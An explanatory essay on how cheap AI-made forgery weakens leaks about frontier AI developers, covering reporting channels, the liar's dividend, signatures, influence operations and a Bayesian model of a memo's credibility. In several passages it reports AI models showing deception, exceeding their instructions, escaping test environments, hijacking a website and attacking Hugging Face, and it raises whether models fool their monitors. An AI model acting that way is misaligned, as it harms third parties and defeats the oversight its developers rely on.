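# Keeping whistleblowing about AI developers credible when forged documents are cheap

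## What AI whistleblowers report and what a document adds

A whistleblower is a current or former insider who reports wrongdoing or danger to someone able to act on it. A leak is the release of non-public material without the organisation's permission, whatever the motive. Whistleblowing doesn't always involve a leak. For example, an engineer might tell the company's board about a skipped safety test. Some leaks also report no wrongdoing or danger, such as when a salesperson sends a price list to a rival.

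In artificial intelligence, most of the attention falls on frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI. AIWI's *Anonymous Sources*, a collection of press-reported cases from an organisation that supports AI whistleblowers, lists 16 anonymous disclosures between March 2025 and February 2026. That is more than all the named cases AIWI had documented over nearly a decade. (AIWI draws the category of "AI safety" widely. One of the 16 concerns slow progress on data centres.)

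Several of these disclosures relied on documents, including a policy manual, an internal chat memo and screenshots. AI tools can now produce a convincing fake of any of these in minutes. This gives outsiders more reason to doubt a real memo and makes it easier for a company that dislikes the memo to deny that it is authentic.

### What insiders can see

Most of what the public knows about a frontier model comes from the company that built it. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) cites a 2024 index that scored 14 major developers on how much they disclose. They averaged 47% for disclosing their models' risks and 31% for disclosing the steps they take against those risks.

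Outsiders know even less about the models that developers use internally. In *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?*, Charnock, Mehta Moreno and colleagues (2026) list questions that they think developers should answer about these models. The questions include how long the models run without a human steering them, what share of changes to the training system a human expert reviews, and whether anyone has tested if a model can consistently fool the software that monitors it. California already requires developers to send the state quarterly summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use, but the law does not specify which of these details developers must include or publish. An engineer on the relevant team could answer several of the questions from memory.

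Test results are the clearest example. In September 2026, OpenAI shelved a model called GPT-6.1 Astra shortly before its planned release. Ray (2026), in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*, reports that the Wall Street Journal broke the news and OpenAI confirmed it the same day. The company's head of safety systems said the model had shown high levels of deception and had gone beyond what it was asked to do. If OpenAI had said nothing, outsiders could not have repeated the tests, because the model had not been released.

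Insiders also know when a company shortens or skips a safety step. According to AIWI's summary of an April 2025 Financial Times story, eight people familiar with OpenAI's testing said the company had cut safety evaluations of its flagship models from months to days. They also said testers had worked on earlier versions of the models than the company released.

Other reports concern security incidents. CP24's *OpenAI agents hijacked German website in previously undisclosed AI breakout this spring* (2026), a Reuters story, describes an episode that became public only in September, through outside research and two unnamed people familiar with the matter. Business Standard's *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn't doing enough about security* (2026), which reprints a New York Times investigation, reports that two employees emailed executives to say that nobody was properly monitoring the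 newest models during tests. The executives replied that the tests had to move quickly so that the models could ship on time. Months later, in a more serious breakout, OpenAI's models escaped their test environments and attacked Hugging Face, an AI start-up. OpenAI says it is committed to safety and acts promptly on reported problems, according to The Straits Times' (2026) summary of the same story.

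Finally, an insider can compare what the company tells the public with what it tells its staff. AIWI lists a 2025 case in which anonymous Meta engineers said the company had submitted a specially optimised version of its Llama 4 model to public benchmarks, rather than the version anyone could download.

Some warnings involve no hidden facts. Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September 2026, after four months and before any of his shares had vested, and said publicly that AI could kill everyone by the end of the decade. He told Mills (2026), in *Scoop*, that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to outlast its competitors. He feared what the pressure to race would lead to. Giving up the shares is decent evidence that he was sincere, but a leaked memo could not confirm a forecast.

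### Who can receive a report

An insider can report to roughly six kinds of recipient, which differ in what they can do about a problem and how well they can check a document.

| Recipient | What it can do | How it can check a document |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The company (a manager, a hotline, the board) | Fix the problem | Look up the original |
| A regulator | Investigate and, where the law allows, order changes or impose fines | Demand the original from the company |
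| Legislators | Hold hearings, write laws | Question the company; some committees can compel documents |
| A lawyer | Advise the insider and carry the report to others | Question the client, and little else |
| The press | Publish | Question the source, find other sources, ask the company |
| The public | Apply pressure | Compare the document with what is already public |

The company is best placed to check an insider's evidence, but it may also be the party at fault. Most insiders still go to the company first. In the six named cases in AIWI's *Case Studies*, which cover technology companies as well as AI developers, four people reported internally before they went outside. Some companies encourage internal reports. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes Microsoft's framework, which offers employees anonymity and protection from retaliation (dismissal, demotion,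 legal threats or other punishment for making a report). But *Call on AI companies publish your whistleblowing policies* draws on interviews with current and former insiders, many of whom did not know, understand or trust their company's reporting system. One found it uncomfortable even to ask about it.

Regulators can demand original documents only where they have authority. The EU's AI Act lets people complain to a market surveillance authority about violations of the Act. Elsewhere, as Bommasani and colleagues point out, a company might violate its own safety policy by releasing a model, yet break no law.

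Employees and employers can also disagree about who counts as a permitted recipient. In autumn 2026 OpenAI fired three safety researchers, one of whom had been a point of contact for an outside evaluator investigating the Hugging Face attack. OpenAI said the three "mishandled sensitive information outside established company procedures". The researchers deny this and say they dealt with outsiders only as their jobs required. This account comes from *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves* (Koch, 2026), an opinion piece by Koch, Alex Turner and Amber Scorah, all of whom help AI whistleblowers and argue their side.

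### Three questions about a leak

When a leaked document appears, people tend to ask whether it is "real". That runs together three questions:

- Is the source an insider?
- Is the document authentic?
- Is its claim true?

Suppose a tester at Larkfield, an invented company, learns that the company released a model without its usual test for help with biological weapons. The tester is afraid to copy the real record, so they ask a chatbot to write a memo on Larkfield letterhead that states the same fact, and they send it to a reporter. The source is an insider and the claim is true, but the document is fake. Larkfield can now show that it never produced the memo, and many readers will then dismiss the claim too. If instead a stranger had found a genuine Larkfield memo on a train, and the memo's author had misread the test log, the source would be an outsider and the document would be real,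 but the claim would be false.

Authentication, which means establishing that a document is what it is said to be, answers only the middle question. How much it helps with the last one depends on the kind of document. In August 2025 Reuters reported on a 200-page internal Meta document that allowed the company's chatbots to engage children "romantically or sensually". The claim was that Meta had such a policy, and the document was the policy, so once Meta confirmed that it existed, as AIWI records, there was little left to dispute on that point. The OpenAI emails, if authentic, prove that two employees warned executives and that the executives put the schedule first, but not that the monitoring was in fact inadequate. Proving that requires corroboration, meaning support from an independent source, such as test logs or the account of someone who ran the tests.

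### Why documents have carried weight

A document made at the time of an event records what people knew and said before anyone had a reason to tell the story differently. A former employee who recalls a meeting two years later may misremember it or have fallen out with the company since. The minutes avoid both problems, though whoever wrote them may also have had an agenda.

Documents also contain details that a third party can check, such as names, dates, project names, version numbers and who was copied in. A forger has to correctly reproduce many small facts that outsiders do not know, and a mistake in any of them can expose the forgery.

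A skilled person would once have needed weeks to forge a 200-page policy manual with consistent formatting and the right tone for each department. Few people had both the skill and the motive, so a document's length and polish were some evidence that it was genuine. With generative AI, forgery takes far less time and skill. A record made at the time is still as valuable as ever if it is genuine. Checkable details also still help, but only when the recipient can find out whether they are correct.

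Cheap forgery also benefits people who call true evidence fake, because the public knows that fakes are common. The legal scholars Bobby Chesney and Danielle Citron named this benefit the liar's dividend. In *Watch out for false claims of deepfakes, and actual deepfakes*, Schiff, Schiff and Bueno (2024) explain Chesney and Citron's argument that realistic deepfakes (fake video, images or audio made with AI) make false claims of fakery easier to believe. Schiff and colleagues tested the idea on political scandals and found that the tactic can work. It would appeal to a company with an embarrassing memo in the newspapers, because the company would only have to leave readers unsure whether the memo was real, not prove that it was forged.

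### Hashes and digital signatures

Cryptography offers two tools that make some of these doubts easier to settle. Both are narrower than they sound.

A hash is a short fingerprint that a computer calculates from a file. The same file always gives the same fingerprint, and a change to any part of the file gives a different one. Under SHA-256, a common standard, the word "hello" produces a 64-character string that begins 2cf24dba, while "Hello" produces one that begins 185f8db3. Nobody has found a practical way to build a second file that matches a given fingerprint.

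Publishing a document's hash, or fingerprint, lets someone commit to the document without revealing it. If a tester publishes the hash of a memo in March and the memo itself in June, anyone can recalculate the hash and confirm that the memo existed, word for word, by March. But a forger can publish the hash of a fake memo in the same way, so a match doesn't show who wrote the memo.

A digital signature deals with that gap. It is a code that shows that the holder of a secret key approved an exact piece of data. In a toy version of RSA, a widely used method, the signer keeps the number 7 secret and publishes the numbers 3 and 33. Suppose the memo's fingerprint is 4. The signer multiplies seven 4s together to get 16,384, divides by 33 and uses the remainder, 16, as the signature. To check it, anyone can multiply three 16s together to get 4,096, divide by 33 and see that the remainder, 4, matches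 the memo's fingerprint. If someone edits the memo so that its fingerprint becomes 5, the check fails. Anybody could work out the secret 7 from numbers this small, but real keys run to hundreds of digits, so in practice nobody can work them out.

A valid signature is strong evidence of a document's origin, but someone who steals the key can also sign, and a company can sign a false statement. The larger problem for whistleblowing is that insiders mostly come across screenshots, chat messages and draft memos, which seldom carry a signature. A missing signature is therefore almost no evidence that a document is forged.

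### Why AI companies are a hard case

Forgery threatens leaks from any industry. At AI companies, several of the usual ways round it are weak as well.

Often very few people know the fact that a whistleblower reports. Former employees told the Washington Post that xAI's safety team had two or three people for most of 2025, according to AIWI. If a memo leaks from a team of that size, a reporter can find perhaps one other person to confirm it, and the company has very few suspects. Even people who leak nothing often fear being identified. *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, an open letter of June 2024 from current and former employees of frontier developers, has 13 signatories, six of whom withheld their names. The letter also criticizes broad confidentiality agreements, which can silence colleagues who might otherwise confirm a true report.

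The material is also technical. OpenAI's testers, for example, allegedly worked on earlier versions of a model than the one it released. Whether that matters depends on how much the model changed between versions, which a general reporter can't judge from a page of version labels and scores. A forger benefits from the same difficulty, because a made-up table of test results looks much like a real one to anybody who has never run the test. The experts who could tell them apart often work for the company or a competitor, and others may have signed non-disclosure agreements. Charnock and colleagues suggest that developers show their most sensitive details to third parties under such agreements, which would increase the number of informed outsiders who are not free to talk.

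If a company tests a model in days, an accurate memo about missing safeguards can be out of date within a week, and the company can then truthfully say that the safeguards are in place. Meta revised its chatbot rules after the Reuters story. If it had done so quietly and refused to comment on the leaked copy, anyone comparing that copy with the current rules would have found that they did not match.

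## How cheap forgery weakens a genuine leak

The credibility of a leaked memo depends partly on how often other people forge similar ones. If almost nobody forges memos about AI companies, a reporter who receives one has good reason to believe it, even before checking it. If dozens of people forge them, an identical memo is much weaker evidence, even though the insider who sent it has done nothing differently.

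### Forged leaks so far

The worry predates generative AI. In *How Long Until Hackers Start Faking Leaked Documents?*, on Schneier on Security, the security expert Bruce Schneier discussed a series of hacks in which attackers stole and published an organisation's files, as happened to Sony and the Democratic National Committee. He wrote that the documents in those dumps were all real, but he expected hackers to start altering them. Slipping one fake email in among thousands of real ones is much easier than forging thousands of documents. The victim would then have to convince the press that everything except that email was accurate, and Schneier thought nobody would believe them.

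The same trick could discredit an honest leak. Suppose an engineer at Larkfield, the invented company, passes on 40 genuine chat messages, and somebody who handles the files adds a fake one. A reporter who checks five of the 41 at random has about a one-in-eight chance of picking the fake. If the reporter misses it and publishes, Larkfield can prove that one message is false, and readers may then doubt the other 40. But sometimes the organisation that complains of forgery is right, and Schneier thinks its arguments should at least be heard.

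In November 2023 OpenAI's board fired the company's chief executive, Sam Altman, who returned within days. Reuters, citing two unnamed sources, reported that several researchers had written to the board before the firing to warn of a discovery that could threaten humanity (summarised in Hetzner, 2023). The discovery reportedly came from a project called Q* (pronounced "Q-star"). But according to The Peak's *OpenAI and the Case of the Mystery Letter*, neither Reuters nor The Information, which also reported on the letter, had seen it. Another source told The Verge that the letter did not exist or had played no part in Altman's exit.

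Meanwhile, a different letter appeared on 4chan, an anonymous message board. It concerned a system called QUALIA, and the writer claimed that OpenAI's model could break two standard forms of encryption, AES-192 and AES-256. Cointelegraph described the letter as "supposedly leaked" and thought the claim was probably false. Turing Church's *The OpenAI drama* quotes Altman's reply when an interviewer raised the subject on 30 November: "No particular comment on that unfortunate leak." Whatever he meant, the remark could not help anyone tell the two letters apart.

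The evidence doesn't establish that the 4chan letter was forged or that the staff letter was real. People doubted the 4chan letter because its contents were implausible and it had no provenance, meaning no record of where it came from or who had handled it. Those are good reasons for doubt, but they don't prove that somebody forged it. The evidence for the staff letter is stronger because reporters at two established outlets had sources for it. But those sources were unnamed people describing a document the reporters had not read, and another unnamed person disputed it.

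More fakes about OpenAI followed in 2026. In February, a "leaked" OpenAI Super Bowl advertisement turned out to be a hoax. It contained no accusation of wrongdoing, so believing it did readers little harm.

OpenAI's *"Tech and Tariffs" Campaign* (2026) describes a network of X accounts that, from late 2025, claimed their ChatGPT data had been compromised and their lives had suffered as a result. OpenAI linked the network to a likely Chinese influence operation, but on circumstantial evidence. The accounts were all new and had few or no followers, they reposted material from the operation, and on one occasion accounts from both groups quoted the same unrelated post within a few hours. The network offered personal stories and no forged documents. OpenAI found no evidence that its models had written the posts about the data or that the rumour had spread beyond X.

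OpenAI's companion overview, *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026), calls the claims about user data "entirely false". The accounts' behaviour is decent evidence that they were fake, but much weaker evidence that there was no breach, because a fake account can repeat a true rumour. Readers largely have to take the word of OpenAI, the company the rumour accused, that no breach occurred.

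Even a failed operation can make honest critics harder to believe. The same OpenAI investigation found Chinese accounts that used ChatGPT to produce material against American data centres, with almost no effect. PC Gamer's *OpenAI says it busted a shadowy Chinese operation that used ChatGPT* points out that politicians who favour data centres were already blaming foreign interference for opposition to AI, and that reports like OpenAI's help them do so, regardless of what the reports conclude. A resident who objects to a data centre for ordinary reasons then has to explain that they aren't part of a Chinese campaign. An engineer who leaks a memo could face the same suspicion.

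In February 2026, OpenAI reported on a ChatGPT user who described a Chinese effort, with at least hundreds of staff, to silence critics. Its dozens of tactics included forging documents and impersonating US officials. The operators also ran AI models on their own machines, where no AI company could see their requests or ban them.

The clearest case of AI-made leaks came in October 2026. OpenAI's *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations* covers a Russian operation, which the company named Dark Clark, and an Iranian one. Dark Clark mainly tried to damage Ukraine's reputation in Latin America. *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT* (Antoniuk, 2026) reports that the operators used ChatGPT to forge "leaked" documents and write scripts for audio recordings, and that some of these fakes appeared online. Some of the false claims spread far enough that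 fact-checkers examined them and officials denied them.

Lautman (2026), in *OpenAI Disrupts Another Russian Influence Operation With Possible Links to Prigozhin’s Network*, notes that OpenAI placed Dark Clark in Category Five on a six-point scale of how far an operation reaches. OpenAI had never before reported disrupting an operation at that level. It put the rumour about ChatGPT data in Category One. But the fake documents don't seem to have earned Dark Clark its rating. NPR's *OpenAI caught Russians and Iranians using ChatGPT for influence campaigns* (2026) describes the episode that spread furthest. The operators posed as education officials in Peru and tricked some schools into holding events about Ukraine that featured Stepan Bandera, a nationalist whose movement sided with the Nazis. A Peruvian outlet reported on one event, a Polish outlet picked up the story, and a Polish member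 of the European Parliament responded.

That episode needed little more than a convincing email. A reporter who checked whether the school event took place would not have caught the lie, because the event was real and the lie was about who had asked for it.

NPR adds that AI-made fakes were a minority of the Russian operators' work, and that the operators mostly used ChatGPT to write reports for their bosses. Lautman notes that some of those reports exaggerated what the operators had achieved, so they are poor evidence of success. But OpenAI confirmed that the news articles appeared.

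The Iranian operators invented seven journalists and placed nearly 100 articles under their names. One outlet, the Middle East Monitor, published at least 21 articles by four of them. Darren Linvill, who studies influence operations at Clemson University, told NPR that AI had helped the operators write text that legitimate outlets took as authentic. He said they would have struggled much more a few years ago. Someone forging a company memo also needs to write text that reads as authentic, although these articles weren't leaks.

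None of these operators forged a safety memo from an AI company. The closest thing to a forged whistleblower report was a hoax about a food delivery company. This is mildly reassuring, but the record includes only fakes that somebody caught. It also relies heavily on OpenAI, which can see how people use its own models but very little of how they use other companies' models.

### Does crying fake work?

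Chesney and Citron's liar's dividend began as an argument. Two groups of researchers have since tested it, both on politicians.

Schiff and colleagues ran five studies with more than 15,000 American adults between 2020 and 2022. Participants read or watched a story about a real scandal, such as a politician's offensive remarks about race or gender. Some then saw a response in which the politician called the story misleading or a deepfake and said that nobody can know what is true with so much misinformation around. Others saw an apology, a denial that did not mention misinformation, or no response. The researchers then asked participants whether they would support the politician, believed the story and trusted the media.

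Calling the scandal misinformation helped the politician when participants had read about it. In one study, 44% of people who read about the scandal said they would not support the politician, compared with 32% to 34% of those who then saw the claim that it was misinformation. The claim also worked on people from the opposing party, so it did more than give loyal voters an excuse.

The drop of 10 to 12 points is the difference between claiming misinformation and staying silent, so some of it may come from denying the story rather than from calling it misinformation. The distinction hardly matters for a whistleblower, because a company that calls a memo fake is both denying the story and claiming misinformation.

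Most of the studies found no effect when participants had watched the scandal on video. Schiff and colleagues suggested that people find it harder to doubt what they have seen. Grohmann, Halle and Appel, in *Deepfake! A Liar’s Dividend for Audiovisual Material*, thought this conclusion was premature because participants had found half of the earlier videos somewhat familiar, and people tend to believe things they have come across before.

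They therefore ran their own experiment in early 2024 with videos that participants were unlikely to know. They showed German participants a genuine clip of a politician from either Texas or Connecticut who slurred words and paused while speaking, and asked them to imagine finding it on social media with a claim that the speaker was drunk. Participants then read one of two invented statements from the politician, either an apology or a claim that the video was a deepfake. After the researchers excluded careless responses, 182 participants remained, most of them students.

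Participants rated the politician's leadership from 1 to 7. They also rated the video from 1 (not manipulated) through 4 (undecided) to 7 (manipulated). The average ratings were:

| Rating | After an apology | After a deepfake claim |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Leadership, Texas politician | 2.97 | 4.39 |
| Leadership, Connecticut politician | 3.01 | 4.07 |
| Video manipulated, Texas politician | 4.09 | 5.21 |
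| Video manipulated, Connecticut politician | 3.32 | 4.12 |

The choice of statement explained about 22% of the variation in the leadership ratings, which is a big effect for a few lines of text. But most of it probably isn't a liar's dividend in the strict sense. An apology confirms that the politician did something wrong, and the experiment had no group that saw a plain denial or no response. The deepfake claim raised leadership ratings by 1.22 points, and Grohmann and colleagues estimated that only 0.20 of those points came from participants believing that the video was fake. The harm that apologising does to a politician's ratings could explain much of the rest.

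The ratings of the video itself are more worrying for anyone with true evidence. The deepfake claim moved viewers of the Connecticut politician from leaning towards "genuine" to roughly undecided. Viewers of the Texas politician were already undecided after an apology, so apparently some people now doubt a video even when the person in it has accepted that it is real.

Neither group found that a false claim of fakery reduced trust in the media. Grohmann and colleagues did find a weak correlation (−0.20) between thinking the video was fake and trusting the media, but this could be because people who distrust the media are quicker to suspect a video.

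Neither experiment involved a company denying a leaked memo or a whistleblower whose evidence was disputed. Grohmann and colleagues knew of only one earlier series of studies on false deepfake claims, by Schiff and colleagues. Any lesson for AI companies is therefore extrapolated from studies of politicians, and the effect of such claims could be larger or smaller for companies.

Some differences favour the company. Leaked evidence about AI is usually text, the format in which Schiff and colleagues found the tactic most effective. They also found some evidence that fact-checks can remove the benefit, but fact-checkers can often find other recordings of a politician's speech, whereas the original of an internal memo is on the company's own servers. Most of the data is also old. Schiff and colleagues finished in 2022, before most people had used a chatbot, and their last study found signs that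 calling real evidence a deepfake might work better as people learn more about deepfakes.

Other differences favour the whistleblower. A politician can often deny a remark without anyone at work contradicting them, but if a company falsely calls a memo fake, anyone who received it could speak up. Readers may also feel less goodwill towards a company than towards a politician. How much a company's denial should change a careful reader's mind is a separate question, which depends on what the company denies and what it would lose if caught lying.

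### How much a document should change your mind

The experiments measure how people react to a claim that a document is fake. We can also work out how they should react to the document itself, at least in a simplified case.

Suppose a reporter hears a rumour that Larkfield skipped a safety test and puts the chance that it is true at 10%. Then the reporter receives what looks like an internal memo confirming it. If the rumour is true, there is a 5% chance that an insider sends a genuine memo. There is also a chance, f, that somebody sends a forged one. For simplicity, assume that f is the same whether or not the rumour is true, that the two kinds of memo never arrive together, and that a genuine memo is always accurate.

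Among 1,000 rumours like this one, 100 would be true and 900 false. The true ones would produce 5 genuine memos. If f is 0.1%, the 1,000 rumours would also produce one forgery on average, with a 90% chance that it concerns a false rumour. On average, 5.1 of the 6 memos would therefore support a true rumour, so a memo should raise the reporter's belief from 10% to 85%.

If f is 5%, the 1,000 rumours produce 50 forgeries, 5 about true rumours and 45 about false ones. The reporter now receives 55 memos, and 10 of them support a true rumour. A memo should therefore raise the reporter's belief in a rumour only to 18%, even though the genuine memos have not changed.

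The general version uses a likelihood ratio, which is how many times more probable a piece of evidence is if a claim is true than if it is false. Write g for the chance that a genuine memo arrives when the rumour is true. The likelihood ratio of a memo is then:

**(g + f) / f = 1 + g/f**

A reader can update a belief by converting it into odds, multiplying by the likelihood ratio and converting back. A belief of 10% is odds of 1 to 9. When f is 0.1%, the ratio is 1 + 5/0.1 = 51, so the odds become 51 to 9, or 85%. When f is 5%, the ratio is 2, so the odds become 2 to 9, or 18%.

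The value of an unchecked memo as evidence depends only on g divided by f, so retaliation that reduces the number of leaks also makes the remaining ones less believable. If Larkfield frightens its staff so much that g falls from 5% to 1%, a memo loses as much value as it would if forgeries became five times as common. With f at 1%, for example, belief after a memo falls from 40% to 18%.

Checking helps a great deal. Suppose the reporter has a test that 90% of genuine memos and 5% of forged ones pass. A memo that passes has a likelihood ratio of:

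**(0.9g + 0.05f) / 0.05f = 1 + 18g/f**

With f at 5%, the ratio is 1 + 18 = 19, and belief rises to 68%. A second test that is equally good and fully independent multiplies the 18 by another 18, so the ratio becomes 1 + 324 = 325 and belief rises to 97%.

| Chance of a forgery (f) | Memo, no checks | One check passed | Two independent checks passed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.1% | 85% | 99% | over 99.9% |
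| 1% | 40% | 91% | 99% |
| 5% | 18% | 68% | 97% |
| 20% | 12% | 38% | 90% |

Passing one check makes up for an 18-fold increase in forgery. Forgery rises 50-fold between the first row (0.1%) and the third (5%), so a memo that passes one check in the third row is still less convincing than an unchecked memo in the first.

The figures in the last column assume that the checks are independent. Say the first check is whether the memo uses Larkfield's real project names, and the second is whether it matches the company's usual format. A forger who has seen one old Larkfield memo can pass both. If every memo that passes the first check also passes the second, the second adds nothing, and belief stays at 68%. If only half of the forgeries that pass the first check also pass the second, while genuine memos still pass each one 90% of the time, belief rises to 79%, compared with 97% for independent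 checks. A reporter would do better to pair the check on project names with one that the old memo wouldn't help a forger pass, such as a call to another person who was in the meeting.

Better forgeries also make a genuine leak less credible, even if forgeries don't become more common. If 30% of forged memos pass the first check instead of 5%, the chance that a passing memo is genuine falls from 68% to 31%. AI tools could therefore weaken a genuine leak both by making forgeries more common and by making each one harder to detect.

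If the memo fails and f is 5%, belief in the rumour falls from 18% to about 11%, very slightly above its level before the memo appeared. A forged memo is almost no evidence of whether Larkfield skipped the test, because we assume people forge memos equally often about true and false rumours. The reporter should therefore ignore the memo and rely on what else is known.

The assumption is debatable, though. Someone who invents a rumour might forge a memo to support it. If forgeries clustered around false claims for this reason, an exposed forgery would be evidence against the rumour. But the frightened tester who asks a chatbot to recreate a genuine record forges a memo because the claim is true, and a company could plant a clumsy fake of a true story to discredit it.

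Nobody knows f for a real memo either. It is the chance that somebody forges a document about this claim and gets it to this reporter, not the share of all documents that are fake. It is presumably higher for a famous company in a public row than for an obscure start-up. OpenAI compares the rumour about ChatGPT data with a 2022 campaign in which fake accounts attacked rare earth companies that might have reduced the world's dependence on China. A frontier developer has rivals with similar motives, as well as pranksters and people with a grudge, so it would be rash to assume that f is tiny.

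### Is any of this new?

A sceptic can fairly reply that people have always forged documents. Schneier had already written that documents on the internet had long been easy to forge, and that someone could change a file's creation date or alter a PDF without detection. OpenAI said that the Russian and Iranian operations "closely resembled complex influence operations of the pre-AI age", with AI making some of the work easier. After OpenAI found that Russian and Chinese operations had used its tools to write comments and translate articles, its investigator told Michigan Public (2024) that such operations still struggled to get people to fall for fakes.

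The sceptic can add that good reporters never relied on a single document. Schneier described how major newspapers consult experts, examine the files themselves and hold tense conversations with governments about papers that officials aren't allowed to admit exist. The right-hand column of the example's table has always applied to these newspapers, so even a 20% chance of forgery leaves them with 90% confidence. And since the experiments concern politicians, a company that called a leak fake might persuade hardly anyone.

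Much of this is right. Even when forgery is cheap, a memo that passes two independent checks at a serious newspaper is still strong evidence. The claim that operations struggle to find an audience is now less well supported. OpenAI reported its first Category Five operation two years later, although a fake email to schools seems to have helped that operation more than any fake leak did.

The sceptic's case is weakest on the reporter's time. Suppose a reporter receives 20 documents in a year, half of them genuine, and needs a day to put each through a first check. After 20 days, about nine genuine documents and perhaps one forgery have passed. If forgery becomes cheap, the reporter might receive 200 documents, still only 10 of them genuine. The same check then takes 200 days, close to a full working year, and passes nine genuine documents and nine or ten forgeries. A second check can separate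 those in a few more weeks. The reporter can still get the right answer about every document, but will have time for little else.

In practice, the reporter would glance at each document and drop most of them, keeping those from people they already know or on subjects they already understand. That favours insiders with contacts in the press. A junior engineer with no such contacts and a true but surprising story about an AI system would be among the first to lose out. AI might also speed up some of the checks, but phoning a second employee takes about as long as before.

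Schneier added that the careful process he described depends on the newspaper having a continuing relationship with the government concerned and caring about getting the story right. He noted that people can leak documents in many ways that involve no independent verification. The 4chan letter took one of these routes and reached technology news sites within days. Readers could check it only by asking whether its claim about encryption sounded plausible. The Iranian articles showed that publication in an established outlet does not guarantee that anyone has checked the material either. According to NPR, OpenAI found that campaigns that placed stories in established media seemed to reach more people than those that relied on fake social media accounts.

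Even when a reporter checks a leaked memo, readers see only the result. The reporter may have become 97% confident that the memo is genuine after speaking to a second employee and comparing the memo with three others, but can't describe either step in print without helping the company work out who talked. Readers who don't already trust the newspaper have only the memo and the company's denial to go on, so the first column of the table still applies to them.

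The delay can also matter more than the result of the checks. If an insider sends a memo about a model that Larkfield plans to release next Friday, and the reporter takes three weeks to reach it in the pile, the warning will be too late even if the reporter then verifies the memo perfectly.

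## Whether to speak by name, report anonymously or hand over documents

An insider who reports something has to decide whether to give their name, and to whom. If they withhold it, they can send documents instead, but these are a weaker substitute than they once were because they are now easier to forge.

### Four ways to report the same fact

Suppose again that a tester at Larkfield knows the company released a model without running its usual test of whether the model would help with biological weapons. The tester has four main options.

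| Option | What the recipient can check | How cheap forgery affects it | What the source risks |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Public statement by name | Whether the speaker worked there, and whether colleagues agree | Very little | Job, lawsuits, future work, unwanted attention |
| Confidential report by name | The same, plus the speaker's answers to detailed questions | Little for the recipient, but outsiders have to trust the recipient | Retaliation if the name gets out |
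| Anonymous report | Only the facts in the report | A lot, because anyone can write a plausible one | Less, but colleagues may recognise a fact that few people knew |
| Anonymous report with documents | The facts and the documents | A lot, because documents used to be hard to forge | Traces left by copying, and legal action for taking the material |

Somebody could post a fake statement under the tester's name, or make a deepfake video of the tester reading it. But the tester can disown it the same day, and a reporter can find the tester and ask. Inventing an employee doesn't work for long either, because people who worked on the team can say they have never heard of that person.

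Suppose, as in the earlier memo example, that a reporter starts with a 10% belief that Larkfield skipped the test. If it did, there is a 2% chance that a tester says so publicly by name. If it didn't, there is a 0.05% chance that a tester makes the same statement through error or spite. These made-up figures give a likelihood ratio of 2/0.05 = 40, so the statement raises the reporter's belief to 82%.

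Reporting anonymously is safer than speaking by name, so more people would do it. Suppose a true rumour has a 5% chance of prompting a genuine anonymous report, and there is a 0.5% chance that somebody invents one whether or not the rumour is true. An anonymous report is then 11 times as likely if the rumour is true (5.5/0.5), and it raises the reporter's belief from 10% to 55%. If invented reports become ten times as common, the ratio falls to 2 and belief rises to only 18%. The named statement still raises it to 82%.

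The other 18% is mostly the chance that the tester is wrong. For example, another team may have run the test a week earlier without telling them. Speaking by name doesn't rule this out, but it lets people ask the tester how they know.

A confidential report keeps most of these advantages for one recipient. A regulator who knows the tester's name can confirm their job and ask which version of the model lacked the test. The public, though, has to trust the regulator's account. The tester also has to trust the regulator to protect their identity, and even a careful regulator can expose them. If only three people knew about the missing test, Larkfield can narrow its suspicion to those three when the regulator requests the test's record.

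An anonymous report works best when it points to evidence the recipient can get from someone else. In July 2024, five US senators wrote to OpenAI after press reports that anonymous whistleblowers had complained about the company to the Securities and Exchange Commission, the US financial regulator. According to Whistleblower Network News, the senators asked about employee agreements that may have stopped staff from reporting risks to regulators. They did not need to know who had complained, because OpenAI could produce the agreements and other employees could describe them. If a manager privately tells one tester to skip a test, there may be no document or other witness to confirm it.

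Handing over documents has lost the most credibility, because chatbots have made convincing internal documents easier to forge, while anonymous letters were always easy to invent. A document still gives the recipient more to check than a letter does. But it also exposes the source more, since companies often log who opens or prints a file, and the source may not know what identifying marks a copy carries.

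The tester can give their name later, but they can't withdraw it once given or undo copying a file. This is a reason to start with the less exposed options when there is time. If a release is only days away, giving their name may be the only way to get attention quickly.

### Jacob Coxon's public warning

Coxon, the engineer who gave up unvested Anthropic shares, spoke by name. He announced his resignation on X on 8 September 2026, after three years of training AI models at OpenAI and then Anthropic. He wrote that "neither company is acting responsibly", as Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”*.

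Within days the post had more than 100 million views. *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet* (Lichtenberg, 2026) compares this with 6.1 million for Jan Leike's similar resignation from OpenAI in 2024 and roughly 1 million for Mrinank Sharma's from Anthropic in February 2026. Three Anthropic researchers then backed Coxon under their own names. Evan Hubinger, who leads the company's alignment science team, put the chance that AI kills all humans within a decade at more than 10%. Samuel Marks wrote that AI developers believe their technology could cause human extinction, and Joe Benton called Coxon's account "broadly accurate".

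Politicians responded quickly. Reuters' *‘AI could kill all humans’* (2026) reports that the reaction was broader than for earlier warnings from AI company staff and included lawmakers who seldom join debates about AI. Days later the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and SpaceXAI said they agreed that AI development needed to slow down (Izaguirre, *AI industry insiders voice alarms to NYC council*, 2026). On 5 October Coxon testified to the New York City Council. The council's speaker, Julie Menin, had invited him, and OpenAI, Anthropic and Google agreed to attend after her office warned that it could subpoena them (The Straits Times, *Ex-Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon to appear at New York City hearing*, 2026).

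It's hard to tell how much of this Coxon caused. More than 1,100 employees of frontier developers had already signed a letter in July asking for ways to slow AI development. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Anthropic worker quits over AI firms 'gambling with our lives'* (2026) notes that OpenAI's chief scientist had said much the same shortly before Coxon posted. Several companies' models had also broken out of test environments. Lichtenberg adds that the public had turned against data centres, and that a belief can spread just because people keep hearing it, whether or not it is true. The size of Coxon's audience is therefore no evidence that he is right.

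His claims differ a good deal in how far anyone can check them:

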